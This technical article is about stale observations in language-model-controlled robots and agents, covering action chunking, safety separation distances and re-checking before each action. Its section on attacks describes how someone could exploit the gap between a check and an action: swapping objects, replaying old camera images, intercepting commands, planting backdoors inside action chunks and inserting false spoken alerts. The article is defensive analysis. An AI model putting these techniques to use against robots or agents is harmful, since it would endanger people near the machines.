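An ordinary benchmark score may not show that a robot is acting on old images. *VLASH* (2025), a method for asynchronous execution, scored 97.2%, 97.1% and 94.6% on a standard benchmark with delays of one, two and three steps, against 96.8% for synchronous execution. The objects in that benchmark don't move until the robot touches them, so a robot can score 97% while using images that would be too old in a kitchen with a child in it.

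Static tests can even favour longer chunks, which reduce pauses and keep the motion consistent. In *When to Switch*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on a real pick-and-place task with 50 trials per setting. It succeeded in 36% of trials when it executed 5 movements per call and in 48% when it executed 20. Their own method, which predicts when the robot should switch from one part of the task to the next, reached 66% with 20. In simulation, however, the success of fine-tuned π0.5 fell from 32.2% with 10 movements to 28.1% with 20. Li and colleagues' moving-object tests also suggest that a middle range of lengths works best. But task success is a poor guide to the right chunk length near people. Yu and colleagues warn that longer chunks make the robot react to new observations less often, so use near people requires additional safeguards.

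### Computing the next chunk while the robot moves

Asynchronous execution recovered much of the lost success in these experiments. Wen and colleagues had the physical arm try to drop the bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 m/s, with a delay of 267 milliseconds. Synchronous execution succeeded in two of five attempts, lazy execution in four and continuous execution in all five. In simulation with a delay of 50 milliseconds, continuous execution set the bowl down more reliably than synchronous execution with no delay at all, because it used more recent images.

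However, swapping in each new chunk when it arrives causes three problems, according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The new chunk may not join smoothly onto the movements the robot has just made, it is based on an old observation, and the robot cannot adjust movements to which it is already committed. Suppose the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Switching suddenly halfway jerks the arm violently, and averaging the two can send it into the obstacle.

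Real-time chunking, the method that Black and colleagues introduced, deals with the join. It works in four steps:

1. While the robot executes the current chunk, the software estimates from recent calls how many movements, d, the robot will make before the next chunk is ready.
2. It freezes the first d movements of the new chunk at their values in the old one, since the robot will make them anyway.
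3. The model fills in the rest from the new image, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. A weight that falls from 1 to 0 keeps the next few movements close to the old chunk and leaves the later ones free.
4. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six two-armed tasks, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match, over 480 trials. They also added artificial delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking worked as fast with the added delays as without them, while synchronous execution slowed steadily. With either added delay, two versions of the averaging method shook the robot so badly that its protective stop triggered.

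This result is easy to overrate for a robot near people, because the tasks tested smoothness and speed, and nobody walked into the workspace. The frozen movements still cannot respond to a change in the scene. For these movements, d was about 6 steps (120 milliseconds) at the start and about 16 steps (320 milliseconds) with the longest added delay. The weighting also keeps the first free movements close to a chunk that the model generated before the change.

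Other fixes have a similar limit. VLASH gives the model the old image together with the position the robot will have reached when the new chunk starts. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) reuses an older interpretation of the scene and trains the movement part of the model to cope with the mismatch. Reuse alone reduced success on a set of long tasks from 92.0% to 85.2%, and the full method raised it to 91.2%. Both methods correct for the robot's own motion, which the software can predict, but neither gives the model information about a person who arrived after the camera took the image.

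### Turning age into distance

Robot safety engineers can already convert delay into distance. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016, gives a protective separation distance for industrial robots that work near people, which is the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before a person walking towards it makes contact. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot applications, includes the specification's requirements for collaborative work, so anyone assessing a new installation should start there. Neither document covers home robots, but the same calculation applies to any machine that has to stop for a person.

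The distance is

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person walks before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot travels during its reaction time, T_r. This time runs from the moment the person could first be detected until the brakes begin to act. S_s is how far the robot travels while braking. C allows for an arm or leg that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

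Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the specification's default when the person's speed isn't measured. The robot moves towards the person at 0.5 m/s and brakes uniformly to a stop in 0.3 seconds, so its average speed while braking is 0.25 m/s. Suppose also that the last three terms add up to 0.2 m.

| Term | Calculation | T_r = 0.1 s | T_r = 2.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | 1.6 × (T_r + 0.3) | 0.64 m | 3.84 m |
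| S_r | 0.5 × T_r | 0.05 m | 1.05 m |
| S_s | 0.25 × 0.3 | 0.075 m | 0.075 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Assumed | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| S_p | Sum | about 0.97 m | about 5.2 m |

The first reaction time is plausible for a dedicated sensor wired to the brakes. The second adds two seconds for a slow vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to detect the person. With these numbers, each extra second of reaction time adds 2.1 m, of which the person's walking accounts for 1.6 m, so halving the robot's speed with the same stopping time reduces the 5.2 m only to about 4.6 m.

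A builder can also start with how far the robot can see and calculate how soon it must brake. If it can see only 4 m along the corridor, it has to begin braking within about 1.5 seconds. With a 38.6-second planner call, the median for GPT-4o in *HiMe*, it would need to see over 80 m ahead if it kept moving during the call and nothing else could stop it.

T_r must cover the worst case, not the average observation age. If a person appears just after the camera takes an image, the robot continues its old movements until one based on the next image replaces them. In the earlier table, that takes up to 350 milliseconds with lazy execution and 200 milliseconds with continuous execution, for which the formula gives about 1.5 m and 1.2 m. These figures assume that the model recognises the person in the first image that shows her and responds by braking, which its training does not guarantee.

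The 0.2 m is a placeholder. A real assessment has to derive C, Z_d and Z_r from the particular sensor and robot, and C alone can be larger than 0.2 m. The formula also assumes that a stopped robot is harmless, which depends on what it is carrying.

### The chance that somebody comes in

The separation distance assumes that a person is approaching. To estimate how often this happens during an errand, suppose that people enter the corridor at random, once every 5 minutes on average. If entries are independent and equally likely at every moment, the probability of at least one during a period t is

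P = 1 − e^(−t/300),

with t in seconds. For the 60-second errand, this is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. If the snapshot came before a 38.6-second planner call, the period grows to 98.6 seconds and the probability to about 28%.

Re-checking every 5 seconds shortens the time an entry goes unnoticed, but it does not change the 18%, because checking a corridor does not stop people from entering it. An entry is equally likely at any point between two re-checks, so the next re-check comes 2.5 seconds later on average and 5 seconds later at most. Without re-checks, an entry at a random moment would go unnoticed until the errand ended, an average of 30 seconds.

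Earlier notice can still prevent harm. The probability that somebody enters the corridor in the 30 seconds before the robot reaches it is about 9.5%, and a re-check at the entrance could let the robot stay out. Once the robot is inside, a re-check every 5 seconds is too slow to protect a person walking towards it. Even with no processing time, a 5-second reaction time requires a separation of more than 11 m.

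A builder should test the model's assumptions against the actual building. The rate of one entry every 5 minutes is invented for the example, and a real corridor is busier at breakfast than at midnight. People often arrive together or follow one another, so their entries aren't independent, and some will come because they heard the robot. The 18% doesn't apply to deliberate changes, because an attacker can choose when to make them.

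The 2.5-second figure is also based on the assumptions that the corridor was empty at the snapshot, that every re-check immediately detects anyone present, and that a person who enters stays until the next re-check. Someone who crosses the corridor in 3 seconds has a 40% chance of entering and leaving between two re-checks, in which case the robot would miss them.

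## How an attacker can use the delay

If re-checks are 5 seconds apart, a person who takes 3 seconds to cross the corridor may cross between two of them by luck, but can do it every time by setting off just after a re-check. Estimates that treat scene changes as accidents therefore understate what a person can do deliberately.

### What an attacker needs

One way to describe an attack is as a rule: if certain prerequisites hold, a certain effect follows. Hussain, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Tree to Model Checker*, write entries from CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, in this form. They then match each rule to the parts of a particular robot system and test whether the attack works there, with and without a countermeasure. For an attack on the gap, the rule could be

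access ∧ timing ∧ missed change → the robot acts on a false assumption.

An attacker has access if they can change either the scene or the data that describes it. Almost anyone in a home can change the scene, but changing the data requires a way into the robot's software or network. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes an attacker who intercepts the connection between a robot and a remote language model and can alter the sensor data the robot sends or the commands it receives. In one example, the model sends a command to stop cleaning, and the attacker replaces it with a command to continue.

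The attacker has to time the change so that it comes after the check and before the robot relies on the fact. The longer that gap is, the less the attacker has to know. Anyone who wants to swap the cups has 15 seconds between the snapshot and the grasp, and only needs to notice that someone has sent the robot for water. Making a change between two re-checks requires better information, but a bystander may be able to get it by watching the robot. For example, if the robot pauses at the corridor entrance to take an image and then moves off, it has probably just finished a check.

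Finally, the change must escape any later check. There may be no further check, the sensor may be unable to detect the difference, or the attacker can undo the change in time. D'Agati and colleagues give the example of an operator who pauses a conveyor and restarts it before the next check. A check that tests only whether the conveyor is running will pass, even though the conveyor stopped in between. Somebody could likewise take the cup away, tamper with its contents and put it back before the robot looks at the counter again.

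A builder can defeat the attack by making any one of the three prerequisites false.

### Why the longest interval matters

If the robot re-checks the scene every 5 seconds, an accidental change goes unnoticed for 2.5 seconds on average, but an attacker who knows the schedule can make a change just after a check and have nearly the full 5 seconds. If the robot also suspends its re-checks for 20 seconds whenever the language model writes a new plan, the attacker can wait for one of those pauses, even though they may be too rare to have much effect on the average.

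The same applies to action chunks. *CheckVLA* (2026) gives the example of a chunk of 50 movements during which an object slips in the gripper at step 15. The model receives no new image until step 50, so at 100 milliseconds per step, the control period in the paper, the slip goes unnoticed for 3.5 seconds. A slip at a random step would go unnoticed for about 2.5 seconds on average, and one at the start for 5 seconds.

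An assessor considering deliberate changes to the scene should ask for the longest interval without a check, including intervals that occur only when something goes wrong.

### Four routes

| Route | What changes | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting an object | Which object the plan refers to | After approval and before the grasp | The robot carries out approved steps on the wrong object |
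| Entering a cleared area | Who or what is in the area | After the last check and before the robot leaves | The robot moves near someone the plan did not allow for |
| Lengthening the delay | The time between check and action | During planning, transmission or confirmation | Other changes have more time to occur |
| Feeding the checker old state | The data about the scene | At the check itself | The checker approves a scene that no longer exists |

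In the cup errand, substitution means swapping in the cup of cleaning fluid before second 15. The two cups look the same on the robot's camera, so the swap would work just as well before the snapshot.

The delay matters more when the approval is based on better evidence than the later check. Suppose the person at the table filled the cup herself and confirms that it contains water. She is right, but the robot's camera can't repeat her check after the swap. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a similar attack on agents that operate a web browser. The user approves a payment to Alice, and the web page then changes the recipient. The paper's defence records the recipient and amount at approval and compares them with the request the browser is about to send. This works because the software can read the exact recipient. A robot could compare the approved cup with the one in its gripper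 only by appearance.

An attacker can enter a cleared area or get someone else to. The protective separation distance already allows for a person appearing at the worst moment, but the earlier example assumed that the person walks. If the person runs at 3 m/s, the distance rises from about 0.97 m to 1.5 m with a 0.1-second reaction time, and from 5.2 m to 8.5 m with a 2.1-second reaction time.

An attacker can lengthen the delay without access to the room. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a catalogue of threats to robots directed by language models, includes attacks that deliberately cause errors so that a robot replans repeatedly. The paper describes this as a way to block the robot's work and use up its paid computing time. Repeated replanning can also make the robot's information older, unless the robot takes a new snapshot for each plan. If people enter the corridor at random,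 once every 5 minutes on average, adding 30 seconds to the errand raises the chance that somebody enters from 18% to 26%. An attacker can therefore make an accident more likely without choosing who enters or when.

A time limit on each approval prevents an attacker from getting an old command through just by delaying it. In D'Agati and colleagues' system, each command carries a deadline, and the software does not release the command after that deadline. The attacker can still stop the work by delaying commands until they expire. The protection depends on accurate clocks and timestamps that have not been falsified, and D'Agati and colleagues assume that the programs issuing commands are not malicious.

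Old data defeats a re-check even when the re-check happens at the right moment. If an attacker replays an image of the empty corridor, the child is missing from the robot's world model however often the robot checks it. The replayed image was accurate when the camera took it, so it may look normal. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* also lists altered status messages, which can mislead the planner about what the robot has done. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), attackers made a robot carry out unauthorised actions while the operator's display kept showing normal work.

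### Evidence from agents that use software tools

*Mind the Gap* examined language-model agents that manage things like bank accounts, calendars and messages. The researchers started with 97 tasks from an existing test suite and removed those designed to test malicious instructions and those that needed only one tool call. They checked the remaining 66 by hand and found 56 in which an early call read something and a later call relied on it being unchanged. This count measures how often an attacker would have an opening, not how often an attack would succeed.

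The researchers tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the main model:

- **Rewriting the request.** A language model rewrote the user's instructions to discourage plans that check something first and act on it later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the sequence of calls.** GPT-4o read the descriptions of the tools and marked pairs that could form a risky check and use. A monitor then watched for those pairs. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the test suite's reference solutions, but only 14% of those that the agent produced itself. The researchers attribute this to the monitor's reliance on tool descriptions, since their own labelling also took account of the request and the plan.
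- **Fusing the calls.** The software combined a risky pair into one call, so that the language model no longer had to interpret the first result before the second call began. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average interval from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average interval between the check and the action fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The drop in vulnerable runs is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain why only 12% of executed runs were vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans (83%) were. If each task ran once, the improvement would amount to about three runs. The shorter interval is the clearer result, and it came from no longer using the language model between the check and the action.

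### Evidence from agents that browse the web

*Atomicity for Agents* tested what happens when the change occurs. The attacker controls a website the agent visits, but the attacker cannot alter the agent, its model or its instructions. The site must keep working normally for human visitors, so the attacker can use only ordinary-looking updates.

The researchers built nine test pages and added five real websites. The cases covered three kinds of change:

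- **The layout changes.** The agent decides to click on a link to an article, and a subscription box appears in the same place before it clicks.
- **The data changes.** The user asks for a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The agent sees a price of $500, which rises to $700 before it buys.
- **Something expires.** The agent reads a one-time password, but the password is no longer valid when the agent submits it. If planning always takes longer than the password lasts, the agent can keep trying without ever logging in.

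All ten open-source agents failed every case involving changed data or expiry. Seven also failed every layout case, and most of those seven clicked on screen coordinates. The other three passed the layout cases because they selected a link or button by its identity in the page's code. If the intended button disappeared, such an agent would usually click nothing, which is safer than clicking whatever had taken its place.

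The researchers then added a defence to one of the agents that had failed every case. While the agent planned, the software recorded changes to the page's code and layout. Immediately before each action, it checked this record and cancelled the action if anything relevant had changed. The researchers ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if the attack worked even once. The failure rate fell from 100% to 0%. Only telling the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

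The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It shortened the vulnerable interval from about 10 seconds of planning to about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the action. The researchers estimated how easily an attacker could hit this remainder. If the planning time is equally likely to take any value from a to b, and the remaining interval has length w, the attacker's best chance with a single timed change is

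p = w / (b − a),

or certainty if w is at least b − a. For planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, this gives 0.13/5, or 2.6%.

A change timed for 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and a change at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of another 1,000. These rates are about a tenth of what the formula predicts, and the researchers acknowledge that real delays do not follow the model exactly. At a 0.2% success rate, an attacker would still have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 350 independent attempts. But a relevant change that comes too early cancels the action and alerts the user, so repeated attempts would be easy to notice.

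### What carries over to robots

The same cause of vulnerability exists in robots, which also observe, spend time planning and then act in surroundings they can't freeze. The cautionary instructions would probably fail for robots too, because telling a planner to be careful does not give it a newer image.

An arm that moves to the cup's recorded position is like an agent that clicks on a recorded point on the screen. If the robot instead recognises the cup and follows it, pushing the cup across the counter will no longer make the robot grasp empty air or a different object. But the robot will still deliver the cup if somebody pours cleaning fluid into it, just as the three agents that used identities instead of coordinates still bought the ticket at the wrong price.

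The 0% failure rate does not apply to robots, because a browser can notify the monitoring software when part of a page changes, whereas a robot has to detect changes with cameras and other sensors, which have blind spots and produce errors. A camera would not record the swap of the identical cups if it happened out of view.

The timing protection may also be weaker for a robot. A website's owner cannot see how long the agent has been planning and has to guess when the final check will occur, whereas a person in the room can watch the robot, which makes b − a smaller in the formula. Suppose the robot takes its last image of the counter 2 seconds before it grasps the cup, and an observer can tell when it takes that image to within 1 second. The remaining interval is then longer than the uncertainty, so the formula predicts certain success for a change that is quick enough. A person can move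 a cup within 2 seconds, although nobody could react within 0.13 seconds.

A website's owner can automate the attack and repeat it on many visitors with almost no effort, whereas a person who keeps swapping cups in someone else's kitchen is likely to get caught.

### Evidence from robots

No published experiment appears to have timed a physical change to fall between a robot's plan check and its action. The claim that an attacker could exploit this delay in robots is therefore an inference from work on software agents, measured delays and related attacks.

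Research has mostly examined other kinds of attack. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 records of attacks on robots and similar systems up to 15 August 2026. Only four cover direct attacks on the world state, which includes object positions, the robot's location and reports of what it has done. By comparison, 29 cover attacks on cameras and other sensors, and 29 cover attacks on the commands a model sends to the robot (one record can count in several categories).

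None of the four attacks is described as a change made after a plan check. Two involve backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and a particular situation later triggers. One inserts false or misleading information through sensor channels, and one interferes with a model's predictions about the physical world. Liu and colleagues warn that the number of papers reflects researchers' attention, not the danger in practice, so having only four records is not evidence that such attacks are rare or difficult.

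The survey also lists eight defences that cover the world state, twice the number of attacks. Many of these defences use the world state to judge whether a plan is safe. Liu and colleagues point out that even a perfectly built plan checker gives false reassurance if someone has forged the state it relies on. A second checker adds little protection if it reads the same forged state.

The closest physical evidence comes from D'Agati and colleagues' tests on emulated and physical industrial cells. They timed pauses to arrive shortly after a program submitted a command to restart a conveyor. When the last check used a copy of the controller's state, it missed pauses that arrived from a few milliseconds to more than 100 milliseconds after submission. A well-timed change can therefore get past a check in control equipment. But the researchers tested ordinary operator actions rather than attacks,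 and they changed a value inside a controller, not the position of an object or person.

### Attacks inside an action chunk

Some attacks use the blind interval inside an action chunk without changing the scene. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), an attacker can time harmful behaviour to begin after the model receives one image and end before it receives the next. A detector that examines only those images may miss the behaviour.

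*SilentDrift* (2026) studies a backdoor of this kind in simulation. Each movement in the chunk starts from where the previous one ended, so small errors add up, and the model can't correct them until it receives another image. Unlike a visitor with a cup of cleaning fluid, the attacker has to tamper with the model before anyone installs it. The robot would need a check on its movements while it carries them out. Checking the scene more carefully before the chunk starts would not help, because the scene has not changed.

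### False alarms that keep a robot from working

A builder can respond to all these attacks by making the robot stop more readily, but an attacker can then keep triggering the safeguards so that the robot gets nothing done.

The strictest re-check refuses to act if anything in the scene has changed. D'Agati and colleagues give a formula for how often this blocks a valid command when changes occur at random:

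P = 1 − e^(−λΔ),

where λ is the number of changes per second and Δ is the time between the two checks in seconds. If something in the kitchen changes every 10 seconds on average and the checks are 5 seconds apart, the robot refuses about 39% of valid commands. If somebody keeps moving things so that a change occurs every 2 seconds, it refuses about 92%. Even if the robot compares only the facts on the plan's list, an attacker can still interfere with those.

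An attacker can also stop a robot with false spoken warnings. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested this on four models that accept text and images. Each model received a household task, a picture of a home and a transcript of nearby speech, then chose from 25 actions for a simulated robot. Steinberg and Gal inserted short false alerts into the transcript, such as an order to stop or a report of an overheating motor. They tried seven sets of instructions, including one that told the model to trust the audio and one that told it to treat the audio as unreliable. The table gives the results for the five most effective phrases.

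| Model | Stopped when told to trust audio | Stopped when told to distrust audio | Disrupted in any way when told to distrust audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70.4% | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.0% | 10.0% | 98.0% |

The last column includes unnecessary calls for human help and turns in which the model acknowledged the warning instead of continuing the task. When told to distrust audio, Qwen rarely stopped but usually used its turn to acknowledge the alert. The attack accounts for only part of Qwen's 98.0% rate in that column, which was 31.5 percentage points higher than without a false alert.

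With these instructions to be distrustful, all four models also responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. None of the seven sets of instructions enabled the models to reliably tell false alerts from real ones, because both can consist of the same words. False alerts about hazards that a camera could rule out, such as a spill on the floor, tended to work less well than the one about an overheating motor, which suggests that independent sensor evidence helps. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying who is speaking before the text reaches the model, or using a separate safety system, but tested neither.

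Steinberg and Gal state that they used a simulated controller and no physical hardware, although Liu and colleagues' survey lists their work as including a real robot. The results therefore show how the models choose actions, and stronger models may choose differently.

Steinberg and Gal warn that robot operators who receive too many false alarms learn to ignore them. An attacker could then make a dangerous change to the scene without anyone responding to the alert.

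## Re-checking before each action

Someone has 15 seconds between the first check and the grasp to swap the cups, whether on purpose or while tidying up. A robot that looks again just before it acts can cut that time to a second or two. The extra look takes time, and it helps only if the robot tests the right facts against a recent, accurate reading.

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that takes one pair of images from a wrist camera, plans a complete pick-and-place motion and carries it out without taking any more images. This works well when nobody else touches the table. When an outside team tested TiPToP on a physical robot, it matched or beat a vision-language-action model trained on 350 hours of demonstrations. But most of its failures came from unstable grasps, which it couldn't detect without new images, and it would miss a moved cup for the same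 reason.

### The procedure

A re-check before an action has four steps:

1. **Observe.** The robot takes new readings of the places it is about to rely on and updates its world model.
2. **Test.** It tests the facts that the next action requires, along with those that later steps and the safety rules still need.
3. **Act.** If all of them hold, it starts the action at once.
4. **Replan.** If one fails, it makes a new plan from the updated world model and sends that plan to the plan checker.

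The facts for step 2 come from the list of assumptions that a builder works out in advance. The test should include facts that later actions depend on, because the next action can be possible when the rest of the plan isn't. If somebody covers the table with shopping while the robot is at the counter, the robot can still pick up the cup, but it will carry it down the corridor and find nowhere to put it. If the robot can't see the table from the counter, it should store the time of its last reading with the fact and test the fact again when the table comes into view.

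In step 3, the robot has to act at once, or the new image will go out of date as well.

A robot can replan without starting over. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a system called ActionReasoning 2.0 that does this. When an action fails verification, the system discards the remaining actions and plans again from the updated scene, keeping the progress it has already verified.

The robot also has to match what it sees now with what it saw before. Quartey points out that when the robot rebuilds the scene from new images, it may lose track of which object the earlier plan referred to, and that the object may now be hidden. If the robot finds a cup on the counter, it still has to establish that this is the same cup as in the snapshot.

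### Checking a program one stretch at a time

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, built a system called VeBot that alternates between checking and acting. A language model writes a program in a small command language with instructions such as "goto" and "grasp". A compiler looks for errors in the program and converts it into a control flow graph, a diagram of which instructions can follow which. VeBot's verifier then works through the graph:

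1. It takes the next instruction and tests it against the current map and the robot's state. A movement must not cause a collision, and an object must be within the arm's reach before the robot can grasp it.
2. If the instruction passes, the verifier adds it to the approved stretch and updates the stored state with the instruction's predicted effects.
3. If the instruction leads into an unmapped area, the verifier can't judge it. It adds a move to the nearest reachable point on the known map and ends the stretch there.
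4. If the program branches on something the robot hasn't observed yet, such as whether a bottle is among the detected objects, the stretch also ends.
5. The robot runs the approved stretch and updates the map, and the verifier resumes from where it stopped.
6. If an instruction would cause a collision, the verifier sends the language model an error message, and the model corrects the program.

In the paper's example, a robot has to fetch a TV remote. Its first destination is in an unmapped area, so it drives to a point nearby, extends the map and continues. Later the verifier finds that the robot can't reach the place where it should deliver the remote, and the language model has to revise that part of the program.

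A stretch ends when the verifier lacks information, regardless of how old its information is. If the home robot had a complete map and a program without branches, all four steps of the cup errand could pass at second 0, and the robot would run them without another check. The verifier would have passed each later step against a predicted state, as in an ordinary plan check. VeBot's conditions also cover only collisions and reach, so a child standing at the side of the corridor would not make a step fail the check. To guard against scene changes with this design, a builder would have to end a stretch before every action that relies on a fact that can change, and add the safety rules to the conditions.

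Nie and colleagues tested VeBot with five language models on 35 simulated household tasks. VeBot completed more than 88% of the tasks with every model, while three other methods completed less than 60%. On 15 tasks with a physical robot in a single room, VeBot completed 12 to 14 (80% to 93%), depending on the model, and the other methods completed 3 to 8 (20% to 53%).

These results don't show how much re-checking helped, because Nie and colleagues didn't test it separately from VeBot's other advantages. The other methods had the language model write Python, which is harder to get right than VeBot's command language. Two of them returned Python's own error messages, whereas VeBot identified the faulty line and explained the problem. The third made no corrections, while the others could make up to five. Nie and colleagues also counted a task as successful if the program ran without errors,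 so a robot that served cleaning fluid could count as a success.

The paper counts rounds of repair, which averaged 1.2 to 1.9 per task on the physical robot, but gives no times in seconds. It leaves re-verifying after unexpected changes for future work, so VeBot's success rates come mainly from correcting bad programs and filling in incomplete maps.

### Asking a model about each condition

*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes VAP-TAMP, a system that checks the scene before and after every action. It takes the conditions to check from the action's description. Before the robot picks up a cup from a table, for example, the cup must be on the table and within reach, and the robot's hand must be empty.

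For each condition, the robot shows a vision-language model its current image, asks the same yes-or-no question in five different wordings, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?", and takes the majority answer. If the answers agree, the robot also asks whether the view is good enough to judge. If the view is poor or the answers conflict, the model suggests a direction, and the robot moves that way and tries again. After the action, the robot tests the expected effects in the same way. When a condition or effect fails, the robot corrects its world model and a symbolic planner writes a new plan.

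In 100 trials on a physical robot, VAP-TAMP completed 88% of tasks. Two earlier systems, OK-Robot and COWP, completed 76% and 69%. People moving objects, perception errors or the robot's own mistakes caused problems in 72 of the trials. VAP-TAMP was also the fastest of the methods tested, despite the time its questions take. The results don't isolate the effect of the checks, because OK-Robot did not move to get a better view and COWP did not plan its motions.

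A simulation separated the checks before an action from those after it:

| Checks used | Average success over five tasks |
|---|---|
| Before and after each action | 66.5% |
| After only | 53.0% |
| Before only | 41.5% |

Checks before an action may look less useful in this result because the simulator introduced only failures of the robot's own actions, such as missed grasps. Half of all grasps failed, and a check before the grasp can't detect a failure that hasn't happened yet. If people had been moving objects between actions, a check before each action would have had more to detect.

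Picking up a cup involves three conditions, so the robot asks at least 18 questions before it moves its arm and six more to confirm that it is holding the cup. If each question took 0.25 seconds, the average for the short success query in MAESTRO, asking the first 18 one after another would take 4.5 seconds. Unless the robot changes its view, all 18 concern the same image, which would be 4.5 seconds old when the arm started to move. Asking the questions in parallel would reduce this delay, while moving to a better viewpoint would increase it and make the evidence for the conditions already tested older.

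VAP-TAMP also limits the number of viewpoints. When it reaches the limit, it accepts the latest majority answer, even if the model's answers still conflict. This is reasonable for completing more household tasks, but when the check enforces a safety rule, a builder should treat conflicting answers as a failed check.

### Comparing the scene with earlier successes

Oloo and colleagues' method requires a person to write down each action's conditions. In *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (2026), Yu, Chae and colleagues have the robot learn them from experience. Before each part of a task, their system turns a new image with depth measurements into a scene graph, which records the objects, their states and how they are arranged. It then compares this graph with stored graphs of scenes suitable for the same action.

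If one of the stored graphs is similar enough, the robot goes ahead without consulting GPT-4o. Otherwise, it sends GPT-4o a description of the differences to check whether the action is still suitable. If it is, the robot stores the new graph and continues. If not, GPT-4o outputs an explanation of the problem and extra steps to fix it. For example, when a cup is already in the coffee machine, the robot takes it out before putting the mug in. The robot consults GPT-4o less often as it stores more graphs.

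Yu and colleagues compared several methods on 150 simulated kitchen tasks, each designed to contain a failure:

| Method | When it checks | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replanning | Never | 0% | 109 s |
| REFLECT | After the whole task | 58.7% | 195 s |
| REFLECT-online | After each part | 66.7% | 169 s |
| GPT-4o with images | Before each part | 50.0% | 210 s |
| Scene-graph comparison | Before each part | 78.7% | 143 s |

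Finding the problem before acting saved 26 seconds compared with finding it after each part, because the robot had less to undo. When the checks happen doesn't fully explain the result, since GPT-4o checked images at the same points as the scene-graph method and did worse than either version of REFLECT. Because every task contained a failure, these figures don't measure how much time the checks add when nothing goes wrong, or how often they would stop the robot unnecessarily.

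The similarity score can miss a single dangerous change. It averages three parts: how well the objects match, how well their relations match, and how similar the pattern of connections is. Suppose the stored graph has nine objects and nine relations, and the new one adds only a child standing near the counter. The first two parts are each 9/10, and the third is at least 8/9, so the average is at least 0.896. The main experiments used a threshold of 0.85, so the robot would carry on without asking GPT-4o about the child. In a graph of two or three objects, an extra one would lower the score much more. A builder can avoid this problem by testing each safety fact separately.

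Mistaken approvals can also persist. The robot stores a new scene as soon as GPT-4o accepts it, before the action has succeeded. If GPT-4o wrongly accepts a dangerous scene, the robot can match later scenes to it and skip asking GPT-4o about them.

Yu and colleagues also tested failure detection on 30 recorded failures of a physical robot arm. GPT-4o detected 57% of them from images and 77% from scene graphs. When the researchers added a list of the objects present, the rates rose to 80% and 83%. Even with the best of these inputs, re-checking the scene before every action would have missed about one failure in six.

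### Looking again before each grasp

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) divides TiPToP's single pick-and-place motion in two. In the paper's system, called Pigey, a vision-language model directs the robot by calling separate tools for grasping and placing. The grasping tool takes a new image, finds the object, plans the motion and closes the gripper in one call. The model therefore doesn't have to make another decision between the observation and the grasp, much as fusing two software calls removes the model from the interval between a check and an action.

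After each grasp, Pigey uses a sensor to measure how far the gripper has closed, and the model examines an image from the wrist camera. If the software reports a successful grasp but the sensor indicates an empty gripper, Pigey counts the grasp as a failure. It then looks again and retries once. If the retry fails, it hands the job to a vision-language-action model. Pigey succeeded in all 20 trials of simple pick-and-place tasks, while TiPToP succeeded in 16.

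The researchers also changed the scene while the robot was working, with five trials of each change:

| Change | TiPToP | π0.5 alone | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape moved while the robot reached for it | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Container removed as the robot touched it | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Object dropped on the empty plate meant for a doll | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bowl moved after the robot released a doll | 0 | 0 | 5 |

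These are among the few physical tests in which somebody deliberately changed the scene in the middle of an action. In the paper's illustrated example with a roll of tape, the check before the grasp did not prevent the mistake. The robot found its gripper empty, looked again and planned a new grasp. Finding out afterwards is good enough here because missing a roll of tape does no harm, but it would not be if the robot had reached into a space where a child had just put her hand.

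Pigey normally puts an object down at a location it recorded earlier, so placing is more vulnerable to scene changes than grasping. If somebody moves the bowl while the robot is carrying the doll, the recorded location is out of date. The checks were also sometimes wrong. Pigey failed in only four of its 150 trials, but in two of those it reported success when the task wasn't complete. Each trial needed between 3 and 15 calls to the vision-language model, and Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the delay makes the system hard to use for fast work.

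### Limits on observation age

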